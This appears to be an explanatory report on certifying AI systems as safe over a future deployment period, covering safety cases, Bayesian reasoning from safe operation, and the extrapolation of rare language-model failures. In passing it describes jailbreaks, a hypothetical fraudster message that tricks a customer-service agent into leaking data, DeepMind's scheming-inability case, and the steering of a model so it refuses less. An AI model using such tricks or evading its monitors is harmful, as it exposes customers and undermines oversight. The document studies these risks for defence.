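# Certifying that an AI system will remain safe over a future deployment period

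## What a certificate says about the future

A safety certificate for an AI system is a certifier's statement that a named system meets stated safety requirements for a stated use and period. The system may be a self-driving car, a program that reads X-rays, or a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of the day). The certifier may be a government regulator or an auditor working under contract. In the European Union, testing organisations designated by governments, known as notified bodies, check many medical devices. For most frontier models, the developer's own safety staff decide whether the model meets the requirements.

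OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal review process. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it and another before it reaches the public, and an internal advisory group and a board committee may look over the result. People outside the company rely on this process much as they would on a certificate, though nobody calls it one. The process could be biased, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons for outsiders to check a developer's argument about its own system.

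The evidence for a certificate comes from the past, whoever signs it. Suppose a retailer wants to use an AI agent for customer service. In March, testers hold 5,000 conversations with the agent, and it never reveals one customer's personal data to another. That result describes the agent's behavior in March, but the retailer wants to run the agent until the following spring, so the certifier signs for twelve months. A customer who gives the agent her address in November is relying on a prediction that it will still protect her data, whether or not anyone has written that prediction down.

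### The claim as a conditional probability

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, put the prediction in plain view. On their definition, a developer has to show that the probability of its AI systems causing a catastrophe during a "deployment window" lies below some threshold, for example 0.1%. The same form works for lesser harms, and with the conditions spelled out it reads:

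P(no specified harm during T | C, U, E, S) ≥ 1 − r

T is the certification period, and r is the risk the certifier accepts. The vertical bar means "given that", and four conditions follow it: the system's configuration stays fixed (C), people use the system only as stated (U), the environment stays as the certifier described it (E), and the safeguards work (S). The probability is the certifier's own judgment, based on the evidence available at signing.

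A figure for r means little without T. If the retailer's agent carries a 0.1% risk of a leak each month, and the months are alike and independent, the risk over a year is about 1.2%. There is also no agreed value for r, and even the values offered as illustrations differ widely. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a case in which the risk becomes unacceptable at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% is for harms of roughly that size (thousands of deaths, or billions of dollars in damage), and over a one-year window it is ten thousand times more permissive.

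The conditions matter at least as much as the number. Customers want to know the chance of a year without a leak, but the certifier has estimated that chance only for a year in which all four conditions hold. Multiplying the estimate by the probability that they hold gives the figure the certifier can justify. If the estimate is 99% and there is an 80% chance that every condition lasts the year, that figure is about 79%. The true chance is probably higher, since many lapses do not cause a leak, but the March tests provide no evidence about what happens when a condition lapses.

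### When a condition lapses

The configuration can change without the retailer doing anything or even knowing. In month four, for example, the supplier of the agent's underlying language model replaces it with a newer version. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that owners of AI applications often depend on models that third parties maintain, so they cannot freeze the configuration that the certifier assessed. The new model may well be safer than the old one, but the March tests did not cover it.

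Vague wording can do similar damage even without an update. DeepMind published a safety case, an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model is unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The external review found no description of what the assured "AI model" included. The term could have meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory, guardrails and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan and act). If the retailer's certificate covers only the language model, giving the agent a memory of past conversations breaks no stated condition, even though the agent might then leak other customers' conversations.

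The stated use stops being accurate when people start using the agent for something else. The certifier assessed an agent that answers one customer's questions about that customer's own orders. In month six, the retailer's staff start using it to search across customer records. Every query now involves many people's data, which no test conversation did. Buhl and colleagues note that a developer may have to explain how it will prevent uses outside the scope, since listing them as excluded does not prevent them.

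Changes in the environment are harder to catch, because they can happen without any action by the retailer. In month eight, fraudsters share a message that gets the agent to treat whoever sends it as the account holder. Clymer and colleagues note that evaluators generally put less effort into finding such tricks than users collectively do after release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. They also give an example that involves no malice. A self-driving car covers a million miles safely, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. Human drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, so the inference may no longer hold even though the car hasn't changed.

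The safeguards can also change. Suppose the agent has a filter that blocks replies containing a second customer's details, and a team that reads the conversations the filter flags. In month ten the retailer halves the team, and the flagged conversations go unread. The filter and the agent still work as before, but one of the assumptions behind the certifier's figure is no longer true. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers check such assumptions after release. For example, if the argument for safety assumes that a model refuses harmful requests at a certain rate, the developer should track the actual rate.

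The certifier does not always have to start over after a lapse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes tying each safety claim to the assumptions under which its evidence remains valid, so that a certifier can see which claims a change affects. If a new component keeps to the same interface contract, a local re-check may be enough. But a change in how the system is divided into parts may invalidate several claims.

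### Safety cases and their scope

Safety engineers usually write such conditions down in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes the classic definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry first used safety cases formally in 1965, and other hazardous industries followed. The developer normally writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. A certificate that rests on a safety case is in effect a sign-off on its argument.

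Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Most of the conditions on which a certificate's claim depends belong in the scope. It should specify the system and its intended setting, and state which later changes the case already covers and which call for an updated one. It should also record further restrictions, such as excluded uses, the assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and a time limit. They give two years as an example of a time limit, but do not derive the figure. Their sample case is more cautious in one respect, since it allows for only one year of expected improvement from better prompting and scaffolding. It also allows for additional training with up to about a tenth of the computing power used in the original training. The developer must prepare a new case once either buffer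 is exceeded.

A competent certifier could write the scope for the retailer's agent on a page or two. The scope is harder to write for a general-purpose model open to anyone with an account, because its stated use is nearly everything and its environment is the public. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody can assess every risk scenario for such a model individually, and that developers may have to fall back on safety cases for particular applications.

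Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI are mostly made at release and rest on testers having found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. This is a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case that the developer builds during development and keeps updating after release. But the difference matters for forecasting, because a reason for safety that lies in the design lasts as long as the design does, while a clean test result supports a prediction only as long as the inputs resemble the test. The certifier may have no good explanation of why they would.

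Developers do not claim that their safety cases are as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that this rigor is hard to match because each new level of capability brings emergent complexity.

### Bounding the period

The simplest limit on T is a date. Nobody can dispute whether it has passed, and some laws set one. But a date doesn't measure exposure or change. If the agent handles 10,000 conversations a month during a trial and a million a month after a national launch, it has a hundred times as many chances to leak something in a year at the higher volume.

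A certifier may instead limit a certificate by use, to half a million conversations or a million miles, for example. But a guarantee can weaken as use accumulates. Dalrymple and colleagues favour systems that carry a formal proof of safety, but such a proof holds only relative to a mathematical model of the world. If that model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system satisfies its specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If each conversation is a step and ε is one in 100,000, the guaranteed probability is about 90% after 10,000 conversations and about 37% after 100,000. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof guarantees only this minimum. Counting use also fails to account for threats that grow over time, so a little-used agent could keep its certificate for years while fraudsters got better.

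The remaining option is to let the certificate run until something changes. This fits the conditional claim most closely, since the certificate ends when one of its conditions no longer holds. The change can be in the system or outside it. Under the scheme in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a certifier could suspend or revoke a certificate if the system changed beyond its approved scope, a serious incident occurred, the evidence turned out to be wrong, or a regulator moved the threshold. But somebody has to notice the change. The retailer's supplier knows that it has replaced the model, but quite possibly nobody who knows about the fraudsters' wording would report it.

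For that reason, several proposals combine an expiry date with a list of triggers for review. In *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, the evaluator reviews a piece of evidence when its validity period ends or when something it depends on changes, whichever comes first. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) proposes that AI governance documents include both limits and name whoever must start the revalidation. It bases this on DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which approval lapses unless the applicant demonstrates that it is still valid. It argues that AI documents usually default to "implicit permanent validity", which in the terms used here amounts to a forecast with an infinite T.

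In a position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose applying the stricter default to the running system as well as to its paperwork. A developer would deploy an AI system for a finite time, and unless the system passed verification again by the end of it, operations would shut down or move to a safe mode. A short period is also easier to verify, because there is less future to cover. For the retailer, safe mode could mean that human staff take over the conversations. A self-driving car on a motorway cannot just switch off its controller, so the proposal adds a trustworthy backup system that brings the car to a safe state. It also includes monitors that look for signs, during operation, that the assumptions about the world have failed, and that can disable the main system before the time is up. If re-verification runs late, a working system stops, and the people who depend on the service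 bear the disruption.

### One model or its successors

Because the formula includes C, a certificate covers one fixed system and excludes any later model, even one with a similar name. Buhl and colleagues make a related distinction between a safety case, which concerns an individual system, and a developer's safety framework, a company-wide policy for all its frontier models.

Developers also make claims about models they have not built yet. Google DeepMind tests its models at intervals against alert thresholds, which it sets below the capability levels it considers dangerous. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company states in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that if a model stays under the alert threshold, it assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay under the dangerous level too. This forecast needs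 different evidence from one about a fixed model. Tests of the current model can show only what that model does, so the company also needs an estimate of how much capability can grow between tests.

The reviewers see a particular difficulty with such an estimate here, because situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances) and some of the skills underlying stealth also make a product more useful. The developer is therefore working to increase the abilities whose absence the safety argument relies on. The reviewers ask that the safety case include a sub-argument stating what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

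A deployed model can be modified in many ordinary ways that fall between leaving it frozen and replacing it with a true successor. Clymer and colleagues require an argument from inability to show that the systems will remain incapable of the dangerous tasks even as they learn or as people modify them during the deployment window. The buffers in the sample case by Buhl and colleagues are meant to quantify how much modification can occur before a single argument no longer holds. The retailer met this problem in month four, when a product that looked the same to it and kept the same name was, for the certifier's purposes, a successor that nobody had assessed.

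## Predicting the next period from safe operation so far

The most direct evidence for a certificate is a period of use in which nothing went wrong. Reliability engineers measure use in demands, which are occasions on which the system could fail, such as a trip, a mile or a conversation. If a system fails harmfully with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, the probability of no harmful failures in n demands is (1 − p)^n.

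### What a clean record shows on its own

In classical statistics, a clean record of n conversations gives an upper bound on the failure rate p. The bound is the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 5,000 conversations without a leak, the bound for the retailer's agent is 3/5,000, or six leaks per 10,000 conversations. The trial handles 10,000 conversations a month, so the clean test in March is compatible with about six leaks a month.

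*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does this calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Once deaths occur, the developer has to estimate their rate. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. More common harms require far fewer miles. Reported injuries are about seventy times as frequent as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars do no worse on injuries.

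Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had already reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software. Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is less strict than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of its many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would need three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets this requirement, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying around the clock more than 340 years.

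Repairing faults as they show up doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system in which total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first, so later repairs improve the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate such low failure rates in systems that rely on complex software, even by combining testing with other kinds of evidence.

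Regulators have responded to this in different ways. Western aviation authorities accept evidence that the developer followed prescribed engineering practices, and do not ask for statistical proof that software is free of dangerous design faults. The British nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing, although the systems it treats this way usually have less demanding targets and form one of several layers of protection.

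### The chance of no mishap over a finite period

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose that the certifier estimate the probability that the system has no mishap over a stated amount of future use, such as a 90% probability that a fleet of cars gets through the next year without an accident caused by its self-driving functions. A certificate with a fixed period needs only this kind of claim, which can be much easier to support than a claim of a very low failure rate.

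The classical bound is a poor guide to this probability. Suppose a car has completed t trips safely and the certifier treats the upper bound, 3/t, as the true failure rate. The chance of another t safe trips is then 5%. Hardly anyone would believe that of a carefully engineered car, because they had some confidence in it before its first trip, and the classical bound doesn't include that confidence.

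Bayesian inference puts it in. From here on, t is the number of safe demands so far and n is the number still to come. Before operation starts, the certifier believes with probability θ that the system never fails, in the sense that its design contains no fault able to cause the specified harm. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes to some failure rate p above zero. A system without faults survives any number of demands, while a faulty one survives t demands with probability (1 − p)^t. The certifier's overall probability of t safe demands is therefore θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^t. For t + n safe demands, the exponent becomes t + n. By Bayes' rule, the probability of n more safe demands, given t safe ones, is the ratio:

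P(n more safe | t safe) = [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(t+n)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^t]

The certifier still has to choose p but has no good grounds for any particular value. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, removes the need to choose. The certifier states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, here the single number θ, and then uses the prior that gives the worst answer while remaining consistent with those beliefs. Here, that means using the p that makes the ratio smallest. Spreading the remaining belief over several failure rates cannot make the answer worse, because the result is a weighted average of the answers for the separate rates.

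If θ = 0.9 and future use equals past use, so n = t, the ratio is (0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x), where x = (1 − p)^t. Its minimum is about 97.4%, at x ≈ 0.487, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 0.72/t. For a car that has made a million safe trips, that is about 0.72 failures per million trips. A much more frequent fault would probably have caused a failure already, and a much rarer one would probably not cause a failure in the next million trips. If future use is ten times past use, the minimum is about 92.7%.

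These results agree with those of Bishop and colleagues, who start from a general prior with probability θ at zero. They report 94% for five times the past use, and the formula gives the same figure. They also list how much prior confidence a certifier needs:

| Future use ÷ past use | θ for 90% confidence | θ for 95% confidence | θ for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
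| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

The bottom row is encouraging because a certifier who is only 50% sure that a system has no dangerous faults can still be 95% confident that it will stay safe for a further period of use one fifth as long as the one already seen. In the top row, most of the confidence existed before the system ran. As n grows without limit, the guaranteed probability falls towards θ, however long the clean record is.

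### Where the prior confidence comes from

Bishop and colleagues think one could plausibly be 90% sure that a simple system in a protected place, such as a self-moving crane in a factory, never fails. The crane's safety may depend on a separate monitor that brakes when a laser sensor detects a fixed obstacle approaching too fast, and engineers can check such a simple function very thoroughly. They do not think this confidence is plausible for cars sold to the public, which meet far more complicated dangers and also have to reach their destinations in reasonable time. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest basing the starting value on the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults, and then allowing for weaknesses in the data.

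For a more complex system, the certifier can replace "never fails" with "fails no more often than q". Bishop and colleagues give the example of a certifier who is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence that a test phase will be free of accidents. According to the table, the certifier can then allow three times as much further driving as has already been done safely. After one car has driven safely for a month, the certifier can allow three cars for the following month, and more after that if those three also drive safely. If the developer stops expanding at nine cars, after a total of 13 car-months of safe driving, the certifier can allow another 39 car-months, which is a little over four months for the nine cars.

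This shortcut works only while q contributes almost nothing to the risk. At 10,000 kilometres a month per car, 100 car-months cover a million kilometres and carry about a 1% chance of an accident at the tolerated rate, which is small compared with the 10% the certifier accepts. Over longer periods, the worst-case prediction treats q as the true rate. If the certifier had started with q = 1 in 1,000, even a billion safe demands would not improve the prediction beyond that. The developer would need other evidence, such as more simulated driving or proofs of particular properties, to justify a lower q.

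A language model alone gives the certifier no basis for a prior at zero, because it normally samples its words from a distribution that gives every possible continuation some chance. Estimating very small chances of a harmful continuation requires separate methods. But a certifier may be able to assign θ to the system around the model. Suppose the retailer's database returns only the records of the customer who has logged in, and the agent has no other source of customer data. The agent then cannot reveal another customer's address, because it never receives it. The access rule is ordinary software that engineers can inspect, and it serves the same purpose as the crane's monitor. The resulting confidence covers only leaks between customers, and it no longer holds if someone gives the agent a memory shared across conversations.

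### From amount of use to calendar time

The confidence horizon is the amount of future use for which the risk of a mishap stays within an accepted bound. If the certifier's prior supports a factor k, the horizon is k times the use so far. If the number of vehicles and the way they are used stay constant, the same factor applies to calendar time. For example, when k is 5, two safe months support ten more.

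A growing fleet reaches the end of the horizon sooner than a fleet of constant size. Suppose a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate and each starts work at once. Total driving is then proportional to t², where t is the time since production began. The past and the horizon together are k + 1 times the past driving, and the fleet reaches that total at time √(k + 1) × t. The horizon in calendar time is therefore (√(k + 1) − 1) × t. For k = 5, this is 1.45t instead of the 5t for a fleet of constant size, so a year of safe driving supports about another year and five months. The result is the same for any constant production rate.

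A sudden increase in fleet size does shorten the horizon. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, an operator runs five vehicles for two years, then starts adding ten a month. With k = 5, the pilot fleet had a horizon of ten years. On the day production starts, the horizon drops to about ten months, although the vehicles are the same and none has had a mishap. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. A regulator could use this calculation to limit how fast a company expands its fleet.

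An online service can grow faster than a factory. Suppose, generously, that the certifier's prior supports k = 5 for the retailer's agent and that the trial has produced 60,000 safe conversations in six months. The horizon is five times that, or 300,000 conversations. The agent would take two and a half years to reach it at the trial's rate of 10,000 conversations a month, but only nine days after a national launch at a million a month.

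### Doubt about the safety argument itself

Early in operation, the risk depends mostly on the chance that the argument for safety is wrong. Suppose a developer argues that its system fails once in ten million demands, and the certifier is 90% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the certifier thinks the rate could be as high as one in a hundred. The chance of a failure on the next demand is then at most

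0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

which is ten thousand times the rate the developer argued for. Had the developer argued for one failure in a billion with the same confidence, the total would hardly change. Halving the doubt would halve it.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, use figures closer to those in aviation. Their certifier is 99% confident that the failure rate is one in a billion, and allows for a rate of one in a thousand if that is wrong. This gives a bound of about one in 100,000. They argue that certifiers should state this doubt openly, because the public can learn very little about the risk of flying in a newly certified aircraft from a claimed rate of one in a billion.

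Engineers sometimes try to allow for doubt by claiming less than they believe. An expert who is 99% sure that a component fails less than once in 100,000 demands may report one in 1,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this is not conservative enough. If the expert can say nothing about the remaining 1% of doubt, the component might fail every time, so the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is just over one in 100. This pessimism has some basis, because expensive systems have gone into service with very high failure rates. The early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy its rocket.

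A second layer of protection can reduce the reliability that the first must be shown to have. During the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that its protection software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that a failure rate of one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware backup. Testers can check that rate, since about 4,600 representative demands without failure would support it with 99% confidence. Testing after the reactor was licensed did support it at a high confidence level.

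Safe operation also reduces the doubt, quickly at first. In the example with one failure in a hundred as the bad case, 1,000 safe demands practically rule that case out. The certifier then has to consider errors in the argument that would mean a lower failure rate, and the least favourable rate is now about one in 1,000. The bound on the probability of failure on the next demand falls from one in 1,000 to about four in 100,000. Reducing it by another factor of ten takes roughly ten times as many demands.

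The same mathematics applies to language models because it does not depend on how the system works, but the inputs are harder to justify. In aviation and nuclear power, a certifier could estimate how often and how badly safety arguments fail from decades of accepted arguments, some of which later turned out to be wrong. Language models have no comparable record, so a certifier who puts 90% confidence in a safety argument has little evidence to check that figure against.

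### Demands that depend on each other

So far each demand has counted as an independent trial. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists reasons to doubt this. Bad weather can put a car through many difficult moments in a row. A software failure can also corrupt the program's internal state, which makes the next failure more likely.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares a model with independent demands against models in which the certifier is only partly sure of independence. When no failures occur, worst-case confidence rises at first in all of them. If there is any doubt about independence, however, it later falls and eventually reaches zero. This is because an unreliable system can run for a very long time without failing if favourable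 conditions persist, and after enough demands this explains the record better than a system that fails rarely but independently. A certifier therefore cannot keep extending a guarantee indefinitely by counting demands, although the worst case assumes an extreme version of this explanation, so the fall does not make safe operation evidence of danger. Salako and Zhao add that if the certifier starts with too little confidence, even testing without failures will eventually lower it.

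For a language model, the bound depends heavily on what the certifier counts. Replies within a conversation depend on each other, because the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next. The certifier should therefore count conversations, which gives a smaller n and a weaker bound. Conversations are not fully independent either. Once fraudsters have a message that works, like the one they shared in month eight, they can use it in thousands of conversations, and every copy of the agent responds in much the same way. Six months without a leak may then mean that nobody had found the message yet.

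Past demands must also resemble future ones. Summer driving is not a fair sample of winter conditions, and a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will later operate. Users of a language model open to the public keep finding new tasks and attacks, so the mix of demands may shift within weeks. The certifier can compare recent requests with those in the record and shorten the horizon when they diverge, but the formula doesn't determine by how much. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, one of Zhao's co-authors concedes that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful for testing other people's claims, because a company's claim is too optimistic if its record would not support it even under constant conditions.

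### Failures, and records that lack detail

The simple version of the argument no longer works after a single mishap, because it relies on the probability θ that the certifier assigned to the system never failing. Bishop and colleagues think a total loss of confidence is reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming in a car meant to have fewer than one per 100 million. Later, that response is too harsh, because a car that exactly meets a target of one failure in 100 million demands still has about a 10% chance of failing within the first ten million.

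Other versions of conservative Bayesian inference allow for some failures, and for these it matters how detailed the records are. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Some logs record which type of failure occurred, while others record only that the monitor failed.

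Until a failure occurs, the certifier needs the same number of clean decisions for 95% confidence whether or not the log records the kind of failure. The results diverge after one failure. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence, a certifier who knows which kind of failure occurred, and has grounds for thinking that neither kind can be vanishingly rare, needs about ten trillion further clean decisions. For a certifier who knows only that something failed, the calculation gives a number about a thousand times smaller. The certifier with less information therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion, even though the method is designed to be conservative.

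If the certifier knows the type of failure but has no such grounds, no amount of further operation restores the confidence. The certifier's stated beliefs allow that a good monitor might never make, for example, a false negative, in which case a single false negative would prove that this monitor isn't a good one. The worst-case prior gives that possibility as much weight as the stated beliefs permit. When the log doesn't give the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

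Their result applies fairly directly to the filters that developers put around language models, since a filter also either allows a reply or blocks it. The records are easier to complete for filters than for cars, because a reviewer can read a blocked reply, whereas investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened if a car had not braked. Failures that nobody notices are a bigger problem, because a record with no reported failures shows that none occurred only if reviewers catch every failure. If the retailer's reviewers spot half of all leaks, then 5,000 conversations without a reported leak support a bound of 6/5,000 instead of 3/5,000. To use that bound, the certifier first has to find out what share of leaks the reviewers spot.

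### Reusing evidence after a change

Every result so far assumes that p stays the same, but a new software version or a new city may change it. Certifiers could discard the old record at each change, but then a developer who updates a system every month would never accumulate much evidence. They could instead keep the whole record, which is defensible only if the system is no less safe after the change. Bishop and colleagues point out that if the developer can demonstrate this convincingly, any error from using the old record will be on the pessimistic side.

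Usually the certifier is only fairly sure that the failure rate will be no higher in the next period. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats that degree of confidence as an input. In its example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now continues into spring and summer with the same software. Weather and traffic data show that difficult situations make up 9% of the new season, compared with 14% of the old, so the certifier is 90% confident that the car's failure rate will be no higher. The certifier is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one of 10,000 driving scenarios. The certifier wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one of 1,000 scenarios in the new season.

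The paper reports that, with 200 failure-free scenarios from the new season and none from the old, worst-case confidence in the claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to about 0.899, and the benefit levels off. The paper estimates that 1,000 scenarios from the old season can replace about 120 from the new.

These figures look too high. The paper omits its proof, and its stated conditions allow a less favourable prior. Suppose the certifier gives a 70% chance that the car fails in one of 10,000 scenarios in both seasons, and a 10% chance that it always fails in winter but fails in one of 10,000 scenarios in summer. The certifier also gives a 10% chance that the car never fails in winter but fails slightly more often than once in 1,000 scenarios in summer, and a 10% chance that it fails at that higher rate in both seasons. This prior satisfies all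 the conditions and gives a confidence of about 0.85 after the same evidence. Without the old season's record, the worst case is about 0.83. The paper's main lesson still holds, if anything more strongly, because a long record from the old setting adds only a little to confidence in the new one.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave analyzing changes to the system itself for future work. Zhao and colleagues had already applied similar methods to new versions of a vehicle, using whatever relationship between the old and new failure rates the certifier can justify. Salako and Muhammad's results hold only between significant updates.

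For a language model in a new setting, the certifier might compare samples of user requests, much as the example compares weather data. A change of model is harder to assess than a change of setting. When the retailer's supplier replaces the model in month four, the agent may already have completed 30,000 safe conversations. To use them as evidence about the new model, the certifier must estimate how likely it is that the new model leaks no more often than the old one. Better average scores on the supplier's tests do not establish this, because retraining can improve a model overall but make it worse at resisting a particular trick. If the certifier cannot defend an estimate, they have to restart the count from zero.

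## Predicting rare failures at deployment scale from small tests

The certifier estimates the number of queries in a certification period by multiplying the period's length by the expected traffic. At a million conversations a month, the retailer's agent will hold 12 million in a year. The most popular language models answer billions of queries a day, while developers' safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands. A model that fails on one query in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing a test of 1,000 queries, but it will fail about 1,000 times in a billion. By the 3/n rule, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures rules out only failure rates above about three in a thousand.

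Counting passes and failures also discards information. Because a language model samples its words, a query that got a harmless reply in the test may get a harmful one next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

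### How close a query comes to failing

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI developer Anthropic, proposes measuring how close each test query comes to causing a failure. The measure is the query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces a specified harmful output. Two queries may both pass the test even though one would fail once in 10,000 tries and the other practically never, and the certifier can use this difference in p.

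If a query has a probability p = 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful reply, a tester would need to sample about a million replies before one harmful reply is likely to appear. Jones and colleagues avoid this sampling in most of their experiments by choosing one harmful sentence in advance and computing the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. But the result leaves out every other wording of the same information, so the true p may be much higher.

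Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful reply using the standard technique of importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, and draw replies from this unsafe version. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the unsafe version. For example, a reply that the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely to write counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. On average, this gives the right answer for the original model. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing replies from the original model directly. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from the original model would most likely include no harmful ones.

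The method requires access to the model's weights, which an outside certifier may not have. It also relies on another AI model to judge which replies are harmful. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single questions to models that do not reason at length before answering.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Even exact values of p for 1,000 queries don't include the one-in-a-million query that a large deployment will meet. Jones and colleagues extrapolate to it in four steps:

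1. Measure p for each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of its rank, expressed as a fraction of the test set (1/1,000 for the top query in 1,000, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on).
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, and convert the score there back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

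The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value tends towards one of three families. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the line is approximately straight far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues justify choosing this family by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel family but doesn't prove that it fits, and they suggest that later work check which family fits in each case.

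Suppose testers measure, for each of 1,000 messages to the retailer's agent, the probability p that the reply contains another customer's address. The top message in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶, and the top message in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in messages multiplies −ln p by 2/3. If the line stays straight, every further tenfold increase multiplies it by 2/3 again. At 10,000 messages, −ln p is 6.1, so the forecast for p is about 0.002. It rises to about 0.017 at 100,000 messages and 0.065 at a million.

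These figures forecast the *worst-query risk*, the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast two other quantities. The *behaviour frequency* is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one message in 51,000 would have an elicitation probability above 1%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each of the n queries once. Of the three, it is the closest to what a certificate is meant to guarantee.

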